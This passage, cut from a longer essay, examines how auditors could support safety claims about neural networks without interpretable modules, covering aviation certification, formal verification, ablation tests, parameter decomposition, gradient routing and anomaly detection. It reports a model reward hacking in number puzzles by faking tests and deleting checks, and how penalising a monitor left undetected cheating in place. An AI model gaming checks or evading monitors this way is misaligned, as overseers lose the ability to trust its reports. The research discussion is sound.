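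*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives as a further reason that traceability assumes the same input always produces the same output. This reason is weaker, since a network with fixed weights can usually meet that condition. The paper also identifies a more serious gap, that no requirement specifies the weights.

Aravantinos and Diehl suggest tracing the training data to requirements instead. A requirement such as "recognise obstacles in urban areas" is too broad, because every picture in the dataset would trace to it and none would have a specific justification. They would divide urban areas into types, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and trace each picture to a type. The human concepts would then describe the situations the network has to handle rather than the network's parts.

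European guidance makes a similar move. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, accepts in its concept paper on machine learning that the parts of a system that learn from data need a different kind of assurance. It asks developers to show, among other things, that:

- the data are correct and cover the full range of conditions in which the system is meant to operate
- performance on new data stays within limits that the developer stated in advance
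- small changes in the training data or the input do not cause large changes in the result
- the network copes with bad conditions, such as fog, and with inputs designed to mislead it.

The guidance also requires explanations for engineers, regulators and accident investigators as well as pilots. Developers must establish who needs an explanation and why, and choose methods that meet the need. At a minimum, explanations for those involved in development should help connect inputs with outputs, detect remaining bias and show that the network has no unintended behaviour. Suitable methods include pictures of what activates parts of an image-recognition network and maps of the pixels that influenced an output. The guidance doesn't require developers to state a purpose for every neuron or module, though EASA admits that its process may not make a neural network's inner design sufficiently transparent.

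*Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, gives a worked example of what can replace the missing traces. They designed a system that reads airport signs and could warn pilots or brake the aircraft before it crosses a holding line without permission. They aimed for level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of failure severity, where A is the most severe. At levels A to C, DO-178C requires developers to trace low-level requirements to high-level ones, but they found no equivalent requirement in a 2023 version of the European guidance.

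They did trace the data, by tagging each image with its airport, weather, time of day and camera position. To make up for the missing trace inside the network, they used two networks with different designs. Different people built them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares the results and blocks the output if the two readings of a sign differ or the two estimates of its position are too far apart. Of the 23 objectives they analysed, they met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the networks instead of the final code, and justified 5 by the two-network design.

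Nobody interpreted a module in either network. The safety argument relies on the networks rarely making the same mistake, and that assumption needs scrutiny. Dmitriev and colleagues chose how far the networks could disagree about position so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. That limit does not restrict how often both networks agree on a wrong answer. Separate teams and simulators make shared errors less likely, but both simulators could leave out the same feature of real airports.

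Aviation therefore shows that a strict safety regime can begin to accept parts without a stated purpose, but only where the consequences of failure are limited. For networks trained on labelled examples, EASA initially excludes the two most critical levels, citing limited operating experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet some objectives. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) likewise reports that conventional methods have worked for some learned systems up to level C but are insufficient above it. This doesn't prove that the higher levels require interpretable modules, since better proofs or longer experience might be enough.

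The comparison with the customer-service model is also imperfect, because engineers can list the weather conditions and distances at which a camera has to read a sign, but nobody can list everything a customer might write. Tracing through the data instead of the network works best when people can describe the full range of inputs. EASA leaves large language models to later versions of its guidance.

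### Which premises survive

The first premise is true, since every safety claim uses human concepts somewhere. The second and third fail as general rules, because a specification or a test can supply the concepts without anyone naming the module. The fourth is partly true. An auditor needs some justification for applying evidence from tested cases to new ones, but that justification can come from something other than an understanding of the modules.

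How much this helps an auditor depends on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Where the human concepts can enter | What still needs testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bound on outputs | The specification | Whether anyone can prove useful bounds for networks of realistic size |
| Separation of parts | The description of the output that should not change | Whether the separation holds for inputs unlike those tested |
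| Sameness of mechanism | People's checks of the trusted outputs | Whether unusual processing is a reliable sign of something that matters to people |
| Absence of a trait | Examples that people label | Whether evidence from recognisable deception applies to deception that people would miss |

The absence of a trait is the hardest of the four to settle. If auditors repeatedly failed to establish it without modules that match human concepts, that would suggest they need such modules for now, but it would not prove that no other method could work.

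## Formal proofs that use clusters without names

A bound on outputs should be the easiest safety claim to support with unnamed modules, because all the human concepts can go into the specification. Computer scientists have tried this on small networks, grouping neurons by numerical behaviour and using the groups in a mathematical proof without asking what any group means.

These proofs usually establish local robustness. Suppose a network correctly labels a picture of a handwritten 7. It is locally robust at that picture if it still labels it "7" whenever each pixel is made lighter or darker by up to some small amount. There are too many altered pictures to test, so a program called a verifier starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron could have. If the lowest possible score for "7" is above the highest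 possible score for every other digit, the network is robust at that picture. The ranges are often wider than necessary, so the verifier may fail to prove robustness even when the network is robust.

Verification is slow. Ladner and Althoff (2023) point out in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* that an exact calculation for a network with *n* neurons of a common type can require solving up to 2ⁿ smaller problems. They group neurons because a network with fewer of them would be easier to verify.

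### Merging neurons that behave alike

Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, shrink the network in the first three of these steps and use the smaller version to prove something about the original in the rest:

1. Run the network on a set of sample inputs and record the activity of every neuron. With 1,000 samples, each neuron gets a list of 1,000 numbers.
2. Within each layer, use k-means to cluster neurons with similar lists.
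3. Keep the neuron nearest the centre of each cluster and delete the others, adding their outgoing weights to those of the neuron that stays.
4. Calculate how far the activity in the smaller network can be from the activity in the original.
5. Run a verifier on the smaller network.
6. Widen the verifier's ranges to allow for the error from merging. If the correct label still has the highest score, the proof carries back to the original network.

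For example, two neurons might both have an activity of 2 and connect to the same neuron in the next layer, with weights 3 and −1. Together they contribute 6 − 2 = 4. Merging them leaves one neuron with weight 3 − 1 = 2, which also contributes 4. If the deleted neuron, the one with weight −1, had an activity of 2.1 instead, the original contribution would be 3.9, so merging would introduce an error of 0.1.

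These errors pass from layer to layer. The bound for step 4 is:

|err⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾| ≤ |*W*⁽ˡ⁾ err⁽ˡ⁾| + ε⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾

Here err⁽ˡ⁾ is the difference between the merged and original activity in layer *l*, *W*⁽ˡ⁾ contains the weights from that layer to the next, and ε⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ is the distance between each neuron in the next layer and the neuron that replaces it. The error in a layer is at most the previous layer's error, scaled by the weights, plus the error from merging neurons in that layer. If the weights can double an error and merging adds 0.01 in every layer, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.63 after six.

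Ashok and colleagues give a small example of step 6. In the merged network, the correct label scores at least 5 and the only other label scores at most 4. Allowing for a merging error of ε, these bounds become 5 − 2ε and 4 + ε, so the correct label is guaranteed to score higher only if ε is below one third.

They tested the whole procedure on a digit-recognition network with six layers of 300 neurons, using 200 images:

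| Neurons removed | Images with a proof for the original network | Time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 197 | 48 |
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 |

In the last row, the verifier still proved the merged network robust on 196 images, but the allowance for error was too large for any of these proofs to apply to the original network. If accuracy had been the only concern, Ashok and colleagues could have removed 39.9% of the neurons and lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. So a smaller network can be almost as accurate as the original without being close enough to it for proofs about the smaller network to apply to the original.

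This method needs near-duplicates, and its data-driven partition groups them into clusters like the ones that dropout produced. The clusters are not components with distinct jobs.

However, the argument for step 6 has a gap. Ashok and colleagues measure ε on the sample inputs, then rely on it for altered pictures that were not in the sample. Suppose one neuron computes max(0, *x*) and another computes max(0, 3*x* − 2). Both give 0 when *x* is 0 and 1 when *x* is 1, so ε is zero if those are the two samples. But at *x* = 1.1, they give 1.1 and 1.3. The 195 results are therefore proofs only if the merged neurons also stay close on the altered pictures.

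*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023), a follow-up by a team that includes two of the original researchers, describes the choice more clearly. Grouping neurons by their weights can give guarantees for any input. Grouping them by activity copies the network's behaviour on typical inputs much more accurately, but makes the error harder to analyse. In their experiments, the error on new data never went far above the error on the data used for grouping. This experimental result is useful evidence, but it can't replace a missing step in a proof.

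### New groups for every proof

Ladner and Althoff avoid the gap by using ranges from the start. They calculate a range for each neuron over the whole set of altered pictures and merge neurons whose ranges lie close to the same value. They then replace the merged neurons' contribution to the next layer with an interval guaranteed to contain it.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three neurons. Two always have an activity of 0, and the third stays between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights to the output are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The method deletes all three and adds that interval to the output neuron's bias, so the new calculation covers every contribution they could have made.

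Ladner and Althoff verified every image they tried on three digit-recognition networks with two to six layers of 256 neurons, while keeping only 5% to 15% of the neurons on average. They kept more neurons when the input could vary more. In a network with six layers of 200 neurons, they kept 29% when each pixel could change by 0.1% of the full brightness range and 56% when it could change by 0.5%. They also tried small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and in one test they kept 61% of the neurons and cut the verification time from 7.4 to 4.2 seconds.

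A new picture generally needs new groups. Two neurons may be grouped together for one picture of a 7 and separated for another, so these groups are even further from named modules than a fixed partition is. The proof works even though it would make no sense to call any of these groups the "7 module".

Reusing work between inputs is difficult for the same reason. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, a 2026 study, examines attempts to prove a property once for a broad set of internal states and reuse the proof for many inputs. This works best when most neurons are stable, meaning each stays either on or off throughout the set. A set broad enough to serve many inputs tends to include many unstable neurons, which make the ranges too loose to prove the property. How often sharing works varies widely with the setting.

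Verifiers can also contain bugs. Elboher and colleagues propose splitting a proof into two parts that a separate program can check. One part shows that the merged network allows for everything the original could do, and the other shows that it satisfies the specification. An auditor could then trust the result without trusting the software that formed the groups. Elboher and colleagues have set out the rules for such proofs but have not yet implemented or tested the method. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) already uses the same kind of merging to explain individual predictions, with a proof for each explanation.

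### Calculating what a network has to guarantee

The methods so far start from a property of the network, but auditors usually care about the system around it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) works backwards from the safety of a whole system to a contract for the network, meaning what the network must guarantee to the other components.

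Their system steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet receives a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller uses these estimates to choose between turning left, turning right and going straight. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

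The researchers left the camera and network out of the analysis. They divided distance and angle into three ranges each, giving nine possible situations, and wrote down how the controller and aircraft move from one state to the next. They let the missing network report any of the nine situations at any time, even if the report was wrong. Software then searched backwards from the unsafe states and ruled out the reports that lead to them. This produced a condition called the weakest assumption. The modelled aircraft stays safe if and only if the network satisfies it.

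Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right. It has to turn left immediately, and three of the nine reports make the controller do that. One is correct, another wrongly places the aircraft near the centre, and the third wrongly has it pointing straight ahead. The contract permits all three because the mistakes make no difference to safety.

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and used its error rates in a probability model. With the rates they list, the network's output for this situation would be exactly right about 31% of the time, but because of this tolerance it would satisfy the contract about 74% of the time. The other 26% of outputs would send the aircraft into an unsafe state. These figures treat errors in distance and angle as independent, as their model does.

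So TaxiNet does not meet its contract in every case. Proving that a network of this kind does would be infeasible anyway, because the network is large and nobody can write down a precise model of the camera, light and weather. The researchers derived a second version of the contract that uses only the network's reports, so a monitor can check it during operation and stop the system when the reports violate it. With nine situations, this version has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. With 303 situations, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and the software took 82 seconds to produce it.

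An automated check confirmed that the modelled system was safe with the monitor. But the probability of an interruption approaches 1 the longer the aircraft taxis, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The guarantee also assumes that stopping is safe, which is reasonable on a taxiway but not in the air.

Nobody had to interpret TaxiNet to get this guarantee, but it is less clear that the method would work for a module inside a network. TaxiNet's outputs are in metres and degrees, and the controller is a few lines of rules. A module in the customer-service model passes numbers with no agreed meaning to seven other modules that are just as hard to analyse. A contract for this module exists in principle, but no current software could calculate it.

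The company could make the problem easier by requiring the model to put any proposed refund in a separate field and having ordinary software write the offer to the customer. The model's contract would then be that the number in the field is no higher than the price paid, and the software could check every number and reject any that was too high.

### Evidence that understanding makes proofs shorter

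The best evidence on the other side comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then tried to prove a minimum for each network's average accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

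First they worked out how the networks do the task. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest usually dominates, and it copies the number that gets the attention. The researchers used different amounts of this explanation in 102 proof strategies. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out:

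| Strategy | Use of the explanation | Operations | Proven average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on every input | None | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check three paths through the network separately | A little | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Simplify the paths further | All of it | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs used more understanding and gave weaker guarantees, but the guarantees would have been weaker still without that understanding. The explanation led to a way to separate large effects from small ones, and omitting this step lowered the last figure from 70.2% to 34.9%.

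The table also shows that a little understanding of the model made the proof much shorter. The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first, and the third is only another 16 times shorter. Much of the first reduction comes from the three paths, which are part of the transformer's design and don't have to be discovered in the weights.

Interpretation has a different role in these proofs than in the argument that modules must be interpretable first. The calculation gives a valid minimum for any network of this design even if the explanation is wrong, though a wrong explanation makes the guarantee weak. Understanding the network therefore helps people find a short proof, but an auditor can check the proof without that understanding. Gross and colleagues did not compare their proofs with ones based on uninterpreted clusters, so the study doesn't show which approach would do better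 on the same task.

The biggest obstacle they found affects both approaches. Their explanation treats several of the network's matrices as simpler than they are, which leaves a small error in each. They could not explain how these errors combine, so they had to allow for the worst case in the proof. This allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, 100 independent errors of +0.01 or −0.01 typically add up to about 0.1 in either direction, but in the worst case they add up to 1.

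Gross and colleagues call this structureless noise, and suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation for why such errors stay small. If so, interpreting the network in more detail would not solve the problem. Ashok and colleagues had a similar problem when their proofs could not be carried back through more layers, because their bound also adds up worst cases from layer to layer. The main barrier to longer-range proofs may therefore be the build-up of errors, whether or not the parts have names.

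*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later extended the approach to a type of layer that earlier accounts of networks trained on modular addition had left unexplained. It describes the layer as doing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up slices.

Researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) addresses this problem with a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof about the model. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes activity in many layers with one shared list of features. People may be able to name many of these features, but the procedure works without the names.

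So far this works only partly. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the guarantee for the whole model was worthless, although the bounds for a single layer of one type were not. Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron at the same time. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Training the crosscoder to keep features apart raised this to 60%, and it still described the model's activity almost as accurately. This line of research began with human explanations and now also uses parts that an algorithm finds.

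### Specifying that a model never deceives

In all these proofs, the human concepts that matter are in the specification: the label "7", a distance of 8 metres from the centre line, and the largest of four numbers. Gross and colleagues state that their type of theorem can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. The rule about refunds is one example, but a specification for deception is much harder to write.

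The company could require every delivery date in a reply to equal the date in its records. This rule is precise enough for a proof, but it concerns accuracy rather than honesty. If the record is wrong, a model that honestly repeats it passes. A model also passes if it writes "Your parcel is moving through our network" to discourage a customer from asking for a refund, because the sentence contains no date.

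Another option is to train a second network to recognise deceptive replies and use its output as the specification. A proof would then show that the model never writes a reply that the second network would flag. The proof would not cover any kind of deception that the second network misses.

Under a definition closer to the ordinary meaning, the model deceives when it tries to make a customer believe something that the model represents as false. This definition refers to the inside of the network, so although the proof method doesn't require interpretation, someone would first have to interpret the network to identify the activity that represents what the model takes to be true.

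Proving that a network never does something is also hard. An average accuracy of 95.3% on the four-number task would still allow about 790,000 wrong answers. Robustness proofs cover every input in their range, but that range is a small neighbourhood around a picture that someone has already labelled. Text has no obvious equivalent of such a neighbourhood, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a message. Checking every message is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ messages of 50 tokens.

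If proofs for large models become practical, the company may be able to prove its rule about delivery dates without naming the eight modules. It should then claim only what the proof shows about delivery dates, because the proof would not establish that the model never deceives users.

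## Claims that one part of a network does not affect another

Instead of proving a rule about delivery dates, the company could claim that one of the eight modules has no effect on them. Call the module B and the network's behaviour on delivery dates X. B could be the module that becomes active for refund requests, dates and closing brackets. The claim is about what happens to X when B's activity changes, so an auditor needs to know which neurons are in B but not what they do.

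Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a claim of this kind for small image-recognition networks. Adapted to the customer-service model, it requires that for every message *x* in a stated set, and every activity *b* that B can have:

|score(*x*, *b*) − score(*x*)| ≤ δ

Here score(*x*) is the model's usual score for a possible answer, such as "Monday"; score(*x*, *b*) is the score after someone replaces B's activity with *b*; and δ is the largest change the auditor will accept.

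People still have to define X and find a way to detect changes in it. A program that searches replies for dates would not detect it if ablating B changed "by the weekend" to "early next week". The auditor has to decide whether such phrases count as delivery dates and, if they do, write a test that covers them.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a test that misses some behaviors can mislead. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to solve number puzzles by writing a short program and a test for it. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passes, or by deleting the check that it had used each number only once. A monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. When the researchers penalised what the monitor detected, the model stopped cheating that way but deleted the check in about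 26% of its attempts. Anyone who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

### Why weak connections are not enough

A partition with a low n-cut or high clusterability has weak connections between modules, but the effect of a connection also depends on the activity that passes through it. Suppose that "Monday" scores 0.5 higher than "Tuesday" when B is inactive, and that B adds to the score for "Tuesday" through a single connection with a weight of 0.1. If B's activity is always between 0 and 3, it can add at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the model still answers "Monday" and the claim that B does not affect the answer is true. If the activity can reach 10, B can add 1 and change the answer to "Tuesday", which makes the claim false even though the weight is the same.

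With several connections, the auditor has to add up the largest possible effects:

largest shift = Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ| × (largest change in activity *i*)

The claim holds if this total is smaller than the decision margin, which is the lead of the best answer over the next best. Twenty connections like the one above, each with activity of up to 3, could together shift the score by 6. The margin also varies between messages, so a shift of 0.3 that is too small to change the answer when the lead is 0.5 can change it on a message where the model is less certain about the date and the lead is 0.2. If B acts through other neurons, their weights can amplify the effect. For example, a shift of 0.3 in a neuron whose outgoing weight is 4 shifts the score by 1.2.

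Golechha and colleagues trained networks to have separate clusters, but some connections between clusters remained. In Pythia-70m, the connections between the four clusters had only 3% of the total squared weight, although they made up three-quarters of all possible connections. A typical connection between clusters was about a tenth as strong as one within a cluster. Connections this weak could be harmless or could change the network's output, depending on how active the neurons are and how large the gap is between the top output and its alternatives. The researchers also separated only the feed-forward layers of their language models, so clusters could still affect each other through attention.

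The auditor therefore needs a limit on B's activity. Tests can't guarantee one, and formal verification often gives very wide ranges for a deep network. The developer could also guarantee a limit by capping B's activity at 3 before it leaves B, though the model might perform worse.

### How an ablation test can mislead

Since useful bounds are hard to calculate for large models, auditors usually ablate B and check whether X changes. The result can be misleading even if the test for X is good.

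Removing one part of a network may not reveal its effect, because other parts may take over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They were surprised to see this even in models trained without dropout, which trains a network to work with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, which make up an attention layer, though the compensation was imperfect and varied between heads.

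Suppose B normally supplies the delivery date, and another module supplies it when B is inactive. Ablating B then changes nothing. This result would support a claim that the company can delete B without affecting delivery dates, but not a claim that B plays no part in producing them. If B became active with the wrong date, the other module might not correct it. The auditor can check for this by giving B the activity it had on messages with other dates. The auditor can also hold the rest of the network at its original activity, so that no other module can compensate, and measure B's direct effect on the score.

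B may also be inactive on the test messages. Perhaps it affects delivery dates only when a customer mentions a product recall, and none of the messages do. Even on ordinary messages, the limit of 3 in 10,000 from the earlier test would allow up to 300 changed dates a day if the model handles a million messages daily. A random sample also doesn't show how often dates would change if someone searched for messages that activate B. The auditor should report how often and how strongly B was active during the test, and should include its activity on messages chosen to activate it.

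A third problem is that the auditor may try only one kind of ablation. Suppose B has two neurons, and one raises the score for "Monday" by 2 while the other lowers it by 2. Ablating both changes nothing, but ablating either one shifts the score by 2. If some message activates only one of them, B will affect the answer. An auditor who ablates neurons only one at a time can also miss the effect of redundant neurons, because ablating one may do nothing while ablating both changes the answer.

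The replacement value matters too, as it did in the ablations by Han and colleagues. Hadad and colleagues measured how often such choices lead to false claims. They used a standard procedure to find circuits in four image-recognition networks, removing one part at a time as long as the output stayed close to the original. They set the removed parts to zero in one version and to their average activity in another. They then used a verifier to check whether the output would stay close for every activity the removed parts could have on slightly altered images. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits passed, depending on the network and the replacement value.

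Running the verifier at every step of the search produced circuits that all passed and were about the same size as before. So true separation claims were possible for these networks, but searches using the usual ablation tests often removed the wrong parts. On the slowest network, the verified search took about 90 minutes per circuit, while the ordinary search took a fraction of a second. All four networks were small, and verifiers can't yet handle the largest models.

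### Adversarial parameter decomposition

For language models, adversarial parameter decomposition comes closest to testing every combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide up a model's weights instead of its neurons, then search for the ablations most likely to prove their division wrong.

They split each weight matrix into many simple matrices called rank-one subcomponents. Each one detects a single pattern in the incoming activity and responds by adding a single pattern to the output. For example, one subcomponent might subtract the second input from the first, then add 2 times the result to one output and 1 times the result to another:

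input (3, 1): 3 − 1 = 2, so it adds (4, 2)

input (1, 1): 1 − 1 = 0, so it adds nothing

On the second input the subcomponent is dormant, and ablating it makes no difference. The method relies on most subcomponents being unnecessary on any given input. Training adjusts the subcomponents to meet four requirements:

- They have to add up to the original weights. A remainder makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.
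- As few as possible should matter on any input. A second network gives each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at every position in the text, and training penalises high values.
- Ablating the unimportant ones, fully or partly and in any combination, should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. An importance of 0 allows any amount of ablation, and an importance of 1 allows none.
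- Each should be simple, so training also penalises subcomponents that matter on many inputs, which might combine several unrelated jobs.

The third requirement involves far too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers test some at random. They choose others adversarially, adjusting the ablations step by step to make the predictions as different from the original as possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme example to show why ablating all the unimportant subcomponents at once isn't a sufficient test. Someone could invent a separate subcomponent for each training text, designed to produce the right output on that text, and mark all the others as unimportant for it. Ablating all the others would leave the output unchanged, even though the subcomponents would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Ablating different combinations of the others would reveal the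 problem, because any left on would interfere and ruin the output.

Each importance of 0 is a small claim of separation: this subcomponent has no relevant effect on the prediction at this point in the text. The method uses no human categories, and nobody has to name the subcomponent. X is the model's full set of predictions, so an auditor who cares only about delivery dates would still have to define what counts as a delivery date.

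The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use after training. On average, 205 mattered at each position in the text. Starting with half as many subcomponents, or up to four times as many, hardly changed how many the method used. This is an advantage over clustering methods, in which the analyst's settings largely determine the number of modules.

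The importance values were fairly accurate under random ablation. The model's average prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.84 when the researchers randomly ablated unimportant subcomponents, and to 2.94 when they removed every subcomponent with an importance of 0. These increases are larger than they look, because the original model had already reached an error of 2.84 about 27% of the way through its training, and 2.94 about 12% of the way through.

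Adversarial ablation changed the model's predictions much more. The KL divergence from the original predictions, which would be 0 if nothing had changed, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320 steps. At 40, the predictions had almost nothing in common with the original ones. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore completely change what the model predicts, and random tests would be very unlikely to find them.

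Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by the ablations people would realistically perform. They don't think a good decomposition has to survive every possible attack, because an adversary can add up thousands of tiny effects that would normally cancel out, as worst-case bounds in formal proofs do. Their standard is reasonable for someone trying to understand or edit a model, but an auditor should be stricter if the claim has to hold against attackers, who can search for inputs that produce unusual combinations of activity.

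The decomposition also shows why single attention heads can be the wrong parts to test. Each attention layer in this model has six heads, which determine the earlier words it draws information from. Researchers would usually call one head in the second layer the "previous-token head" because it attends mostly to the previous word. But the two subcomponents most responsible for this behaviour have substantial weight in several heads. Ablating one of them sharply reduced attention to recent words, while ablating other subcomponents of the same type had little effect. An auditor who ablated only the previous-token head would leave part of the mechanism in place.

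The method doesn't require subcomponents to have names, but many were easy to describe. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". To measure this, the researchers gave a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. When they ignored importance values below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as the features from leading methods that decompose activity.

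That may not hold for larger models, although the team's post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready to use at scale. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested the method on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. It scored 0.20 on the same type of test, the score expected from guessing. The paper's own method, which links each part of the weights to a feature of the model's activity, scored 0.62. This method drops the requirement that unimportant parts can be ablated in any combination, because the requirement had mixed or negative effects in the paper's experiments. The resulting parts are easier to describe, but without that requirement they provide less support for a claim of separation.

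### Training a capability into a chosen region

The tests described so far look for separation in a finished model. Developers can also create separation during training, using gradient routing. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced this method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), partly as an alternative to understanding the whole network. They consider full understanding unnecessary if developers can control the few mechanisms that matter for safety.

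In ordinary training, a model makes a prediction, and the gradients determine how every weight should change to improve it. With gradient routing, developers first label some of the training data, for example as biology. The whole network still makes the prediction, but on labelled data the method blocks or reduces changes to weights outside a chosen region. The ability to predict biology text builds up in that region, so developers can delete the region to remove the ability.

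The resulting claim is that the rest of the network can't do biology on its own. The labels supply the human concept, and nobody has to interpret how the region works.

If the labels were perfect, developers could leave the labelled data out of training. Cloud and colleagues think routing has an advantage when some examples have no label, because of an effect they call absorption. Once the region has learned useful features from labelled biology texts, it also helps to predict unlabelled ones. This reduces the prediction errors on those texts, so the rest of the network learns less from them. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal state. That dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

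They also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 700 million parameters by routing 20 related words. Deleting the region at first harmed the model's performance slightly more on ordinary text than on text about hazardous biology, so the region was not separate from the model's general abilities. A little further training on ordinary text repaired most of that damage. After the researchers retrained the model on two examples of the biology text, its error on that text was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

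Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much knowledge ends up outside the region. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and routed the Spanish to the region, but left 20% of it (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

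Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and measured how quickly it relearned the subject. It needed 350 steps of retraining to match an ordinary model, as did a model that had never seen articles on biology or closely related subjects. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning method needed only 50. This suggests that routing had kept most of the knowledge out of the rest of the network, whereas the standard method had mainly suppressed it. But they measured only prediction error, and a model with a higher error may still be able to do something dangerous.

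Routing doesn't always produce a region that developers can remove without harming the rest of the model. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to confine memorised text to certain neurons. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary one even with those neurons in place, and removing them hurt its general performance more as training went on. The experiment also stopped ordinary text from changing the memorisation neurons, a stricter separation than Cloud and colleagues used for biology, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, developers have to test the rest of the model after deleting a region.

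Later work has extended the method to more subjects and larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as training without that subject. When half the data had no labels, their method removed the subjects more thoroughly than leaving the labelled data out of training. But larger models remained better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, so an auditor should measure both what a model can still do and how much ability it has lost. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in its production models.

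Ward and colleagues applied routing to a behaviour instead of a subject. In the number puzzles, they let the model keep the reward for cheating, but whenever the monitor detected cheating, only a removable region of the network learned from that attempt. Deleting the region reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. When they deleted the same region without having routed anything to it, the rate was about 22%. Cheating that the monitor could not detect never became common during this training, perhaps because the model was already getting its reward from detectable cheating. In six simpler tasks where undetectable cheating did occur, deletion reduced that too.

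They also fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on solutions to coding tasks. Half the solutions cheated, and the researchers labelled one in five of those. After deletion, the model didn't cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when prompted to. With so few tasks, the true rate could still be about 3%, and the researchers trained only one model this way.

These regions match human concepts in the sense that deleting them harms a named ability much more than others. But the match comes from the training labels and the tests, and nobody has described what happens inside the regions. Gradient routing is therefore evidence that a module can support a safety claim without anyone interpreting it, but not that such a claim can be made without a human concept.

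The company could try the same approach with deception by labelling deceptive replies and routing them to a region that it later deletes. It would be relying on the region to also absorb deception that nobody recognised. The results on cheating give some reason to expect this, but Ward and colleagues warn that deletion can fail if what the region learns from detected cases doesn't carry over to undetected ones. An outside auditor with a finished model can't use routing without training the model further, and can only test whether the developer's separation holds.

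## Detecting unusual mechanisms without interpreting them

To test a claim of separation, an auditor has to choose a part of the network in advance, such as module B, but often nobody knows which part will cause trouble. The company could instead claim that today's refund refusals arise in the same way as refusals its staff have checked, and watch for exceptions. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do this by flagging an output if the model seems to have processed the input differently from trusted inputs.

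### The diamond in the vault

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, which works mainly on the theory of AI alignment. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) contains the standard example. Cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model is excellent at predicting what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but can't tell from the predicted picture, because it would look the same if a robber swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the cameras.

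The model may still reach that picture in different ways, so the proposal has three steps:

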